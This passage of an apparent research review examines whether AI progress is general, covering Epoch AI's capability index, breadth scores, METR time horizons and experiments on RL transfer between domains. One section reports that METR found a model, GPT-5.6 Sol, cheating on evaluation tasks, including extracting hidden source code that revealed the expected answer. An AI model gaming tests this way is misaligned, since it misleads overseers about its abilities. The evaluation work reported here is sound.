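Burnham describes two extreme explanations for the general component. In the deep explanation, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the contingent explanation, models have many independent abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work before each release.

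Suppose a company's new model gains 10 points in mathematics and 10 in law. Its researchers may have found a way to make the model reason more carefully, which helped with both. Or one team may have bought mathematics problems while another hired lawyers to write cases. The published scores would be identical. In terms of the invented list of 10,000 kinds of work, the contingent explanation is the case with no transfer, and the deep one is the case where a single round of training covers nearly the whole list. The explanations only make different predictions about work that developers have not done:

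| Situation | Deep | Contingent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody trains for a certain ability | It improves with the others | It stays where it was |
| A developer concentrates on one field | Its models improve in other fields too | Its models fall behind in other fields |
| Investment in new training data stops | Any general advance still helps everywhere | Progress stops field by field |

AI has looked narrow at some times and general at others. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict text from the web began to beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

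Burnham considers the Claude component slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. A milder version of this pattern was still present in September 2026. Epoch AI also calculates the index for single fields, where a mathematics score of 170 means that a model does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general index of 170. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports these figures:

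| Model | General ECI | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

Astra's scores in its two fields differ by 6 points, while Astra scores 36 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Specialisation is therefore small compared with the gains leading models share. But this doesn't favour the deep explanation, because developers who work hard on every field would also produce a large shared gain.

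Burnham thought companies' spending on training tasks for particular industries might be stronger evidence than the Claude component. But he recognised that companies could be buying these tasks even if training on them transferred well. Patel's argument from the same spending has the same weakness.

Psychologists have had a similar dispute since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. According to Krakauer, the first component usually accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human tests, about what Burnham found for models. Some psychologists attribute this component to a single cause, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain. Others think it is statistically real but has no single ability behind it, either because each test draws on many small mental processes and any two tests share some of them, or because abilities help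 one another to develop.

The idea of overlapping processes suits language models. Following long instructions, noticing one's own mistakes and keeping track of many steps help on nearly every benchmark. Improving any of these skills would raise many scores at once, but teaching a model tax law would still take separate work. Transfer would then help progress somewhat, but not as much as the deep explanation implies.

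### Testing the explanations on something unusual

Burnham proposes telling the explanations apart by finding a benchmark of something unusual that has not leaked into training data, and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. If they do, a general ability is extending to tasks that nobody prepared for. The age of the models is less of a problem for this test than for ordinary correlations, because on a strict contingent view, scores for an ability that nobody worked on should not rise at all, even over several years.

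Burnham saw two difficulties. Outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model whose training data are secret. And people pay more attention to a benchmark when the best models do badly on it, so the well-known "unusual" tests will be a biased selection.

By August 2026 there was some evidence of this kind, though Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still listed the cause of the correlations as an open question. Models had improved at Epoch AI's secret game, which developers are unlikely to have trained them on after pretraining. They also did nearly as well on MirrorCode when writing in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both results count against the strict contingent view, but the tests resemble familiar tasks, so they show transfer only between fairly similar tasks. Epoch AI considers it less clear how well abilities transfer to less familiar tasks,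 such as those where answers are hard to check.

ARC-AGI-3 shows that such results are hard to interpret even when the test is new. Between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's score in the standard harness rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, while its general index rose only from 162 to 166. A small gain in general ability could produce that jump if games without instructions have a steep slope, like the invented benchmark above. Practice on similar games could also produce it. Results for many models with nearly the same index would help to separate these explanations, because a general ability should give those models similar scores. Models with similar ARC-AGI-2 scores did very differently on the games, but this is only weak evidence against a single general ability, because ARC-AGI-2 is just one test.

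### Scoring breadth directly

A model can get a high ECI by doing well on hard benchmarks and still have serious gaps in its abilities. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure breadth directly. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed defining AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and skilled in mental tasks as a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from the leading statistical theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, reasoning, working memory and the storage of long-term memories, and averaged a model's scores on them. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%.

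Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Suppose a model scores 90, 90 and 10 on three abilities. Its arithmetic mean is (90 + 90 + 10) ÷ 3 ≈ 63. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the cube root, is ∛(90 × 90 × 10) ≈ 43. The harmonic mean penalises the low score even more and is about 25. A model that scored 63 on all three abilities would get 63 on all three averages.

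All three belong to one family of averages, with an exponent p that sets how heavily a weak score counts:

M_p = ((s₁^p + … + s_n^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Setting p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean and p = −1 the harmonic mean, and the geometric mean is the limit as p approaches 0. Fourati's coherence score is the average of M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. For the model with scores of 90, 90 and 10, it is about 43. Under this measure, GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%.

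GPT-5's low figure depends heavily on a single zero, which it got because it could not store long-term memories. One zero makes the geometric mean zero whatever the other scores are, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but using 1% of full marks instead would give about 39%. Fourati argues that the coherence score is more realistic because GPT-5 scored similarly badly on ARC-AGI-2 (10–18%). But percentages on two unrelated scales can be close by chance, and later models scored over 90% on ARC-AGI-2.

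A strict average is appropriate when a job needs every ability and nothing can substitute for a missing one. For example, an accountant who forgot every client overnight would be much less than 90% as useful, even with every other skill intact. But notes can partly replace memory, and OpenAI's memory features greatly improved GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. Whether a missing ability is a bottleneck therefore depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself.

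Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the mathematics score rose from 40% to 100% and the reasoning score from 0% to 70%, but the scores for speed and both kinds of long-term memory did not change. This counts against the strictest version of the deep explanation, in which everything improves together. A defender could reply that the ability to store memories depends on how developers build a system, so nobody should expect better reasoning to provide it.

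The ADeLe Team's method, published in *Nature* in 2026, keeps a model's whole ability profile. It defines 18 abilities in advance, rates how much of each a task requires, and compares these ratings with the model's profile to predict whether the model will succeed. The team tested the predictions for GPT-4o on kinds of task left out when fitting them. Given one task that GPT-4o solved and one that it failed, the method gave the solved one a higher chance of success about 85% of the time. Predicting success on new tasks is closer to what forecasters need than a single average, but the published tests stop at models from 2024 and early 2025.

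### Putting people on the same scale

The general component describes how language models differ from one another, but it doesn't describe people well. Most people do almost perfectly on simple visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models do the opposite, so a single score can't correctly rank people against those models on both tests.

An August 2026 extension of the index deals with this by giving each test-taker four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has its own weights for the four abilities, and their weighted sum replaces C in the logistic formula. The extension also includes nine levels of human test-taker, from the average person to committees of experts. The four abilities that emerge correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests.

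The best models were above every human level on scientific knowledge. They had just reached the level of a skilled generalist on long practical tasks, and on abstract puzzles they were probably above the average person but below experts. When AI reaches "human level" therefore depends on which ability and which people the forecaster means.

These positions are uncertain. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, so the calculation relies on assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even with these assumptions, the human levels came out in different places in four of ten runs, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles. The estimates also predate GPT-6 Astra. The need for several abilities is better supported than the exact rankings, because the version with four abilities predicted left-out scores far better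 than the version with one.

If a general ability underlies the models' scores, it isn't the one that makes some people do better than others on tests. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay about measurement, predicts that a single factor would explain scores much less well if people took the models' benchmarks or models took IQ tests. It gives the example of an imaginary bat scientist who admires human vision but rates human sonar as very poor.

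### How much is a point worth?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a 10-point gain should be as impressive from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. The essay objects that benchmark scores can't establish this. They show that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap comes from the logistic curve Epoch AI chose. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and from 50% to 88% as two. A curve with a different shape might fit the scores equally well but give different distances.

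The essay acknowledges that the choice of curve makes little difference to the overall picture in practice, since the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models. The benchmarks are a greater concern in the essay, because people design new ones to distinguish between the models available at the time. If progress in AI slowed down but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, scores could still climb from near 0% to near 100% as quickly as before, and progress would look steady. The calculation can detect this only by assuming that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, the scores establish only the order of the models, not the distances between them. The essay suggests that a change in the mix of benchmarks probably explains at least part of the index's apparent acceleration in 2024.

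Even a perfect measure of how well models answer benchmark questions would not measure how useful they are at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two models with the highest ECI, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

The ECI's lack of a natural unit doesn't affect the case for a general component, because rank correlations use only the order of the models. But it is a serious problem for anyone extrapolating the index to say how fast AI is improving. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so the same progress is a straight line on the ECI and an exponential curve on time horizons. Epoch AI hopes to give the points a meaning outside the benchmarks by tying them to an economic quantity, such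 as the extra revenue that one more point brings.

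## Does progress on software tasks carry over to other work?

METR's time horizon measures AI in human working time, a unit that has meaning outside benchmarks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to complete tasks at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Nearly all the tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so anyone who uses the measure to forecast general AI has to assume that progress in those fields extends to other work.

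### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the people it hires as professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the measure, these people earned extra for speed or success and had to stop after eight hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long.

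Next, each model attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR then fits a logistic curve, the same S shape that Epoch AI uses for its index, to the model's successes and failures:

chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50%. The slope averages about 0.6 on METR's original tasks, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. With that slope, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. It would reach 80% on tasks of about 24 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of about 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would require a large number of very short tasks.

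The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault.

Task length predicts success only roughly, even on these tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, then estimated to have a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

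### A clock for general AI

METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In a later version with more tasks, METR put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from one working day to one working month in about a year and a half.

Many forecasters extrapolate from progress on software tasks to other work. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* takes the recent pace of progress as a sign that AGI may be about three years away.

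These forecasts depend on the software trend being reliable and on it carrying over to other work. A model that can do a month of programming might be unable to do an hour of nursing, and METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs.

### What METR found in other fields

In July 2025 METR used existing scores on nine benchmarks to test how far the trend extends. For some benchmarks it had only an overall percentage for each model, so it assumed a slope of 0.6 and calculated which horizon would produce that percentage, given the estimated task lengths. METR warns that any single result is noisy (*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, 2025).

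| Field | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, competition maths, software and competitive programming | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

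METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but the level of ability differed enormously between fields. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, people succeeded about 73% of the time and typically needed 112 seconds, according to *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, while the best systems of the time scored a little over 40%. Trouble using the mouse explains some of this gap, since OSWorld's creators traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate clicks. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because models also did badly on WebArena, where they could read the structure of a web page directly.

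A low level matters less if the growth rate is the same. A fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings, which takes about two years if each doubling takes four months. At the pace of Tesla's system, closing the same gap would take more than nine years.

Models have no meaningful time horizon on video questions because longer videos were only slightly harder for them. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suggests that questions about long videos don't require more steps than questions about short ones, whereas long programming tasks usually do, and each extra step is another chance to fail. What a job paid predicted success even less well than video length did. On a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, pay had no significant correlation with whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded.

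The parallel trends are encouraging for forecasters, but they aren't evidence of transfer, because developers could have produced them by working on science, mathematics and computer use separately. Such separate work could also explain the correlations between benchmarks. Tesla's slow progress isn't evidence against transfer, because the company trains its driving system separately from the language models in the other rows.

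METR acknowledges that its nine benchmarks cover a narrow part of the economy. The two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and the benchmarks test hardly any of the main skills of either. Researchers may also tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect AI to improve soon, which would make progress look more uniform than it is.

### Are developers training for this kind of task?

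METR chooses tasks that are self-contained, have clear instructions and have results that a program can check. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks with the same properties. A critic can therefore argue that the time horizon rises quickly because developers train models on this kind of work, and that the rise is weak evidence of progress on work that is hard to grade.

METR says in its cross-domain study that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to improve AI performance on them through reinforcement learning. It doesn't know how large the gap is between performance on benchmarks and on real tasks, or whether that gap is a constant factor or a difference in the rate of progress. A constant factor would delay the automation of other work by a fixed time, while a difference in rates would make the delay grow every year.

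The timing of the recent acceleration gives the criticism some support. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. The post predicts that growth will slow once RL takes up a sizable share of computing budgets, which implies that the rapid expansion of RL caused much of the speed-up. If so, AI may be improving at closer to the old rate on work that is hard to train with RL. That rate is still fast, since tripling every year turns a one-hour horizon into 81 hours in four years.

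METR replies that it never offered the measure as a horizon for all work. It expects horizons across economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. This is a good defence of METR, but not of forecasters who use the software trend to predict when AGI will arrive.

### Beyond 16 hours

Since May 2026 METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of its tasks are that long. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of those, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar criticism of an earlier version of the task set, which had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that determined which model led in 2025.

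Cheating causes further trouble. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more of it than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended mainly on how METR treated such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
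|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

Two re-analyses suggest that the growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR treats its estimates of the times people take to complete tasks as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in these times, and doubling times changed by less than 10%. However, a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not check whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short and could also distort the doubling time.

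A doubling of AI time horizons can represent different amounts of progress, depending on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks of two minutes, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons required little improvement in ability, and the later growth represents more progress than the plot suggests.

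*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in an update on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is ahead of most expectations. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast, made when the longest time horizon was about five hours, that gave a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026 and only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

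### Messy work and judgement

Most jobs are messier than METR's tasks. Instructions are incomplete, other people are involved, and no program can decide whether the result is good. METR's original paper found that models did worse on the messier tasks in its own collection. Code that passes every test can also still need rewriting before a colleague could use it. In a later study, models did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

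METR's tasks also leave out knowledge of a particular project or workplace. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would often need less time, so a two-hour horizon often covers less than two hours of that person's normal work. The skill of Patel's biologist depends on this kind of knowledge, in this case of how one laboratory prepares its slides.

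The November update tested judgement directly. Models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result is better evidence about transfer, because evaluating AI is close to the machine-learning work that models do so well. An unfamiliar subject is therefore unlikely to be the main problem. A better explanation is that the answers are hard to check, which makes RL hard to use.

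These results come from a single date, though, so they can't show whether judgement has stalled or is improving from a lower level, as computer use was in 2025.

### Uneven results inside OpenAI

Success also varies greatly within one field and one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often coding agents complete its own researchers' tasks without human help. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also gives the rates by length:

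| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, doubling task length lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points, while success rates on the two kinds of work differed by 54 points. Task length could explain some of the 54-point gap if the coding tasks were longer, but the kind of work evidently matters a great deal.

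If the typical tasks in the two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, fitting METR's formula to the October figures gives a rough 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. That is far below the working week in METR's update. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI's tasks come from everyday work and an attempt succeeds only if no human intervenes. If OpenAI estimated the times for its own researchers, who know the code, they would also be shorter than METR's times for newcomers.

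The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes, which is less certain because it lies well below both bands. Growing from 50 minutes to 2.2 hours in seven months means doubling about every five months. OpenAI's everyday research would then resemble computer use in METR's cross-domain study, where the horizon is much shorter than for METR's software tasks but grows at a fairly similar rate. But researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents between March and October, and that alone could raise or lower the success rate.

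## Does training on one kind of task improve performance on others?

METR's time horizons and OpenAI's success rates show where models do well, but not why they improved. Between two releases, a developer may change the pretraining data, the RL tasks and the surrounding software, so outsiders can't tell whether training in one field caused the gains in another. Researchers can test this by controlling what a model is trained on.

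Ideally, researchers test a model in several fields, train a copy in one of them, and then test the copy in all of them. Suppose a model scores 40% in maths and 30% in law, and after maths training it scores 60% and 36%. The six-point gain in law seems to come from the maths training. But if another copy practises crossword puzzles and gains five points in law, only one of the six points comes from maths in particular, and the other five come from something that any practice would teach, such as giving a clear final answer. Training several copies, each in a different field, helps to separate the effect of a particular field from the effect of practice in general.

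### Eighteen models and three experiments

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) first compared 18 open models that other developers had trained with RL against the models they were trained from. The comparison used 16 benchmarks in three domains: maths, programming, and "knowledge-intensive" reasoning, which covered medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the domains each model had been trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others.

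Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own domain, so these averages are less informative than they look. One programming model gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 outside it. Its starting model solved only 0.5% of the problems in MBPP, an easy programming benchmark, while a smaller model from the same family solved 67%. The larger model could probably program but didn't present its answers in a format the test could read. The loss outside programming is also misleading. The trained model improved on six of the nine outside benchmarks, but the average counts every question equally, and a fall from 62% to 18% on a legal benchmark outweighed the gains.

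The second part of the study comes closer to the ideal design. Hu and colleagues took a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already learned to reason by training on a larger model's solutions. They trained three copies with the same RL method, each on 40,000 problems from one domain. The table shows accuracy on six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before | Maths training | Programming training | Knowledge training |
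|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 74.7% | 78.9% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 84.2% | 87.1% | 84.7% | 85.2% |
| MBPP (easy programming) | 47.4% | 51.4% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (harder programming) | 17.5% | 20.3% | 15.8% | 18.3% |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6% | 58.5% | 59.1% | 58.4% |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0% | 44.7% | 47.2% | 41.4% |

Maths training helped with programming but not with law, and it hurt performance in finance. When Hu and colleagues pooled all the benchmarks outside the domain each copy was trained on, none of the three copies had improved significantly.

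Hu and colleagues conclude that RL gains transfer between tasks that require similar reasoning. To measure similarity, they had one language model solve tasks from every benchmark and another label each step as planning, calculating, checking and so on. They then compared the mix of steps in each pair of domains using the Jeffreys divergence:

J = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of steps of type i in the two domains, and J = 0 when both domains have the same mix of steps. The divergence was 0.18 between maths and programming, 0.29 between maths and knowledge tasks, and 0.69 between programming and knowledge tasks. This fits the finding that maths training helped programming more than it helped law or finance.

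But J is the same in both directions, while transfer differed. Training on knowledge tasks improved performance on maths, but training on maths worsened performance on knowledge tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that looser reasoning includes structured reasoning. The evidence for this is weak, because the copy trained on knowledge tasks got worse at them overall, so whatever it learned that helped with maths was evidently not a general skill at those tasks.

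### An experiment that found broad transfer

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found much broader transfer. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, on maths problems alone. One copy learned by RL and the other by imitating a larger model's worked solutions (supervised training).

| Benchmark | Before | Supervised training | RL |
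|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (maths) | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

RL raised the score on all 12 benchmarks in the study, eight of which had nothing to do with maths. Supervised training improved maths almost as much but damaged several other abilities. In RL a model learns from its own attempts, so it can improve while changing relatively little. Supervised training teaches it to imitate another model's writing, and Huan and colleagues found that this changed its internal activity and choice of words much more than RL did.

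Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain outside maths by the average relative gain in maths. For RL, the ratio was about 80% on other reasoning tasks. Most of that comes from the planning benchmark, where a rise from 10.7% to 65.4% counts as a relative gain of more than 500%. Without that benchmark, the ratio would be about 15%, which still indicates transfer, but much less than the 80% figure suggests.

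### Why the experiments disagree

Both groups used the same RL algorithm, so the training method doesn't explain the disagreement. Model size doesn't explain much of it either. Hu and colleagues' 18 models included some with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones did not transfer more reliably.

A better explanation is that the models differed in what they could already do. Qwen3-14B-Base had only been pretrained, so practice at almost anything might have taught it to reason step by step and finish with a usable answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had learned those habits before the experiment began, so it had mainly maths-specific skills left to learn. This explanation fits one of Hu and colleagues' own checks, in which they repeated the maths training on a Llama model that had not learned to reason at length. Its accuracy outside maths rose by 1.4 points instead of falling.

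Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of the starting model more directly in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma 3 12B, a Google model of similar size already trained to follow instructions, on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not help on every other task.

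Cheng and colleagues explain this by the strategies a model tries. In their simplified theory, RL removes the strategies that training doesn't favour and leaves the relative frequencies of the others unchanged. For a new task, this gives:

chance of a working strategy after RL = P(favoured and works) ÷ P(favoured)

Both probabilities on the right describe the model before RL. Suppose it uses algebra on 50% of problems, lists all the cases on 30% and draws a diagram on 20%, and that maths training leaves only the first two strategies. On a new task that can only be solved by listing the cases, its chance of choosing the right strategy rises from 30% to 30 ÷ 80 = 37.5%. On a task that needs a diagram, it falls from 20% to zero. Real training stops before a strategy disappears, but the same training can still help with one task and hurt another. The effect also depends on how often the model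 used each strategy before RL, which differs between Qwen and Gemma.

Qwen's answers partly support the theory. Across 240 questions with 16 attempts each, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy the original model had not used in its 16 attempts at the same question. The original model might have produced those strategies in a larger sample, or RL might have created them.

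### Maths may be a poor teacher

Most of these experiments train models on maths because the answers are easy to check. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) compared six domains and found that training on maths did not always help most with other tasks. With the same training budget, models trained on questions about tables gained 14.6 points of accuracy on simulation tasks, while models trained on maths gained 5.0.

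How a task is graded also affects how far the training carries over to other tasks. In the experiments of *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), some models practised on ordinary chat requests and were graded by a reward model (a second AI model that scores answers). They improved at maths and programming nearly as much as models that had practised maths with a program checking their answers. But models trained with a checking program soon stopped improving on open-ended tasks, whatever requests they practised on. METR found that models are weak at messy work. If the result holds for larger models, more practice at checkable tasks won't be enough to fix that weakness, but practice at messy work could improve performance on both kinds of task.

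Training on professional work has also produced some transfer. Mercor, which sells training data, trained the large open model GLM-4.7 on tasks from law, consulting and finance. *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the model's score on a separate test of professional reasoning rose from 52.5% to 58.2%. Medicine was among the fields that improved most, although the training didn't include it, while finance slipped slightly despite being included. In one medical example that Robinson examined, the original model chose the right categories of tests but left important details out of its answer, and the trained model included them. This improvement reflects thoroughness, which is useful in any profession, rather than medical knowledge. Mercor benefits commercially from such results, and Robinson doesn't report a comparison with a copy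 of the model trained on unrelated tasks.

### A "GPT-3 moment" for reinforcement learning

All these experiments used a narrow range of training tasks, which might be why transfer was patchy. Before GPT-3, developers usually pretrained a language model on general text and then trained it separately for each task. GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, because it had learned from a wide range of text. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict a similar change once developers train models in thousands of varied RL environments, and they expect the resulting models to adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. An environment is a task, or a generator of similar tasks, together with a way to grade attempts.

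Barnett and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model released in January 2025, to estimate how much experience this would take. R1 trained on about 600,000 maths problems. A person spending five minutes on each would need 50,000 hours, or about six years without a break. R1's RL used roughly 6 × 10²³ computing operations, and matching the scale of a leading model's pretraining would take about a thousand times more. A thousand times the experience is about 6,000 years, and Barnett and colleagues give 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude. They assume that future models will attempt each task about as many times as R1 did. If the models made twice as many attempts, they would need half as much material.

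Barnett and colleagues propose getting this many tasks by having models reproduce existing software, much as MirrorCode does, and grading the results against the original program. They doubt that this alone would automate all work, since a model could become an excellent programmer and still be a poor manager. They work at Mechanize, which sells RL environments and so has a commercial interest in the prediction.

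Small-scale experiments provide good evidence that training on a wider variety of tasks improves performance on new ones. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments, each a program that generates and checks one kind of problem, such as sorting numbers or solving Sudoku. They trained four small models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of these and tested them on 50 others. Every model did better on the unseen kinds of problem as the number of training environments grew. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the improvement came from variety rather than the amount of data.

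Variety also helped a model that had stopped improving on its original mixture of maths, programming and other tasks. Training on all 400 environments raised its average on six outside benchmarks by 3.4 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours, while continuing the original training raised it by 0.5 points in 3,600 GPU-hours. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) similarly reports that 20,000 artificial programming problems spread over four environments improved maths performance more than 25,000 real contest problems did.

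It is unclear whether adding training environments still helps once there are thousands of them. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns in training models to use software tools, because going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten, so the second gain should be smaller even without diminishing returns. These studies also measured how well models did on new tasks, not how quickly they learned them from a few examples, the ability that made GPT-3 remarkable.

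In August 2026, Burnham wrote for Epoch AI that it was entirely possible, but not established, that models had already crossed such a threshold and were "getting better at everything all at once". His evidence was their progress on Epoch AI's secret game and on programs in rare languages, both fairly close to familiar tasks. By October, some models had also begun to improve with practice at Earthborne Rangers, which is closer to the quick adaptation that Barnett and colleagues predicted. But outsiders don't know how many environments those models trained in.

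### Ord's estimate of what RL costs

Training at this scale could be very expensive. In October 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argued in *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* that performance improves much more slowly with extra computation for RL training than with extra computation for reasoning when the model answers a question. His main evidence is a pair of charts of maths competition scores that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times more computation for reasoning raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for RL training raised it from about 33% to 66%.

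Both lines are roughly straight when each step along the horizontal axis multiplies computation by ten. Reasoning therefore gained about 30 points per step, and RL about half as much. Going from 20% to 80% takes two steps of reasoning but about four of RL, or 10,000 times more computation. (The rounded scores give about 4,300 times, which shows how rough the estimate is.)

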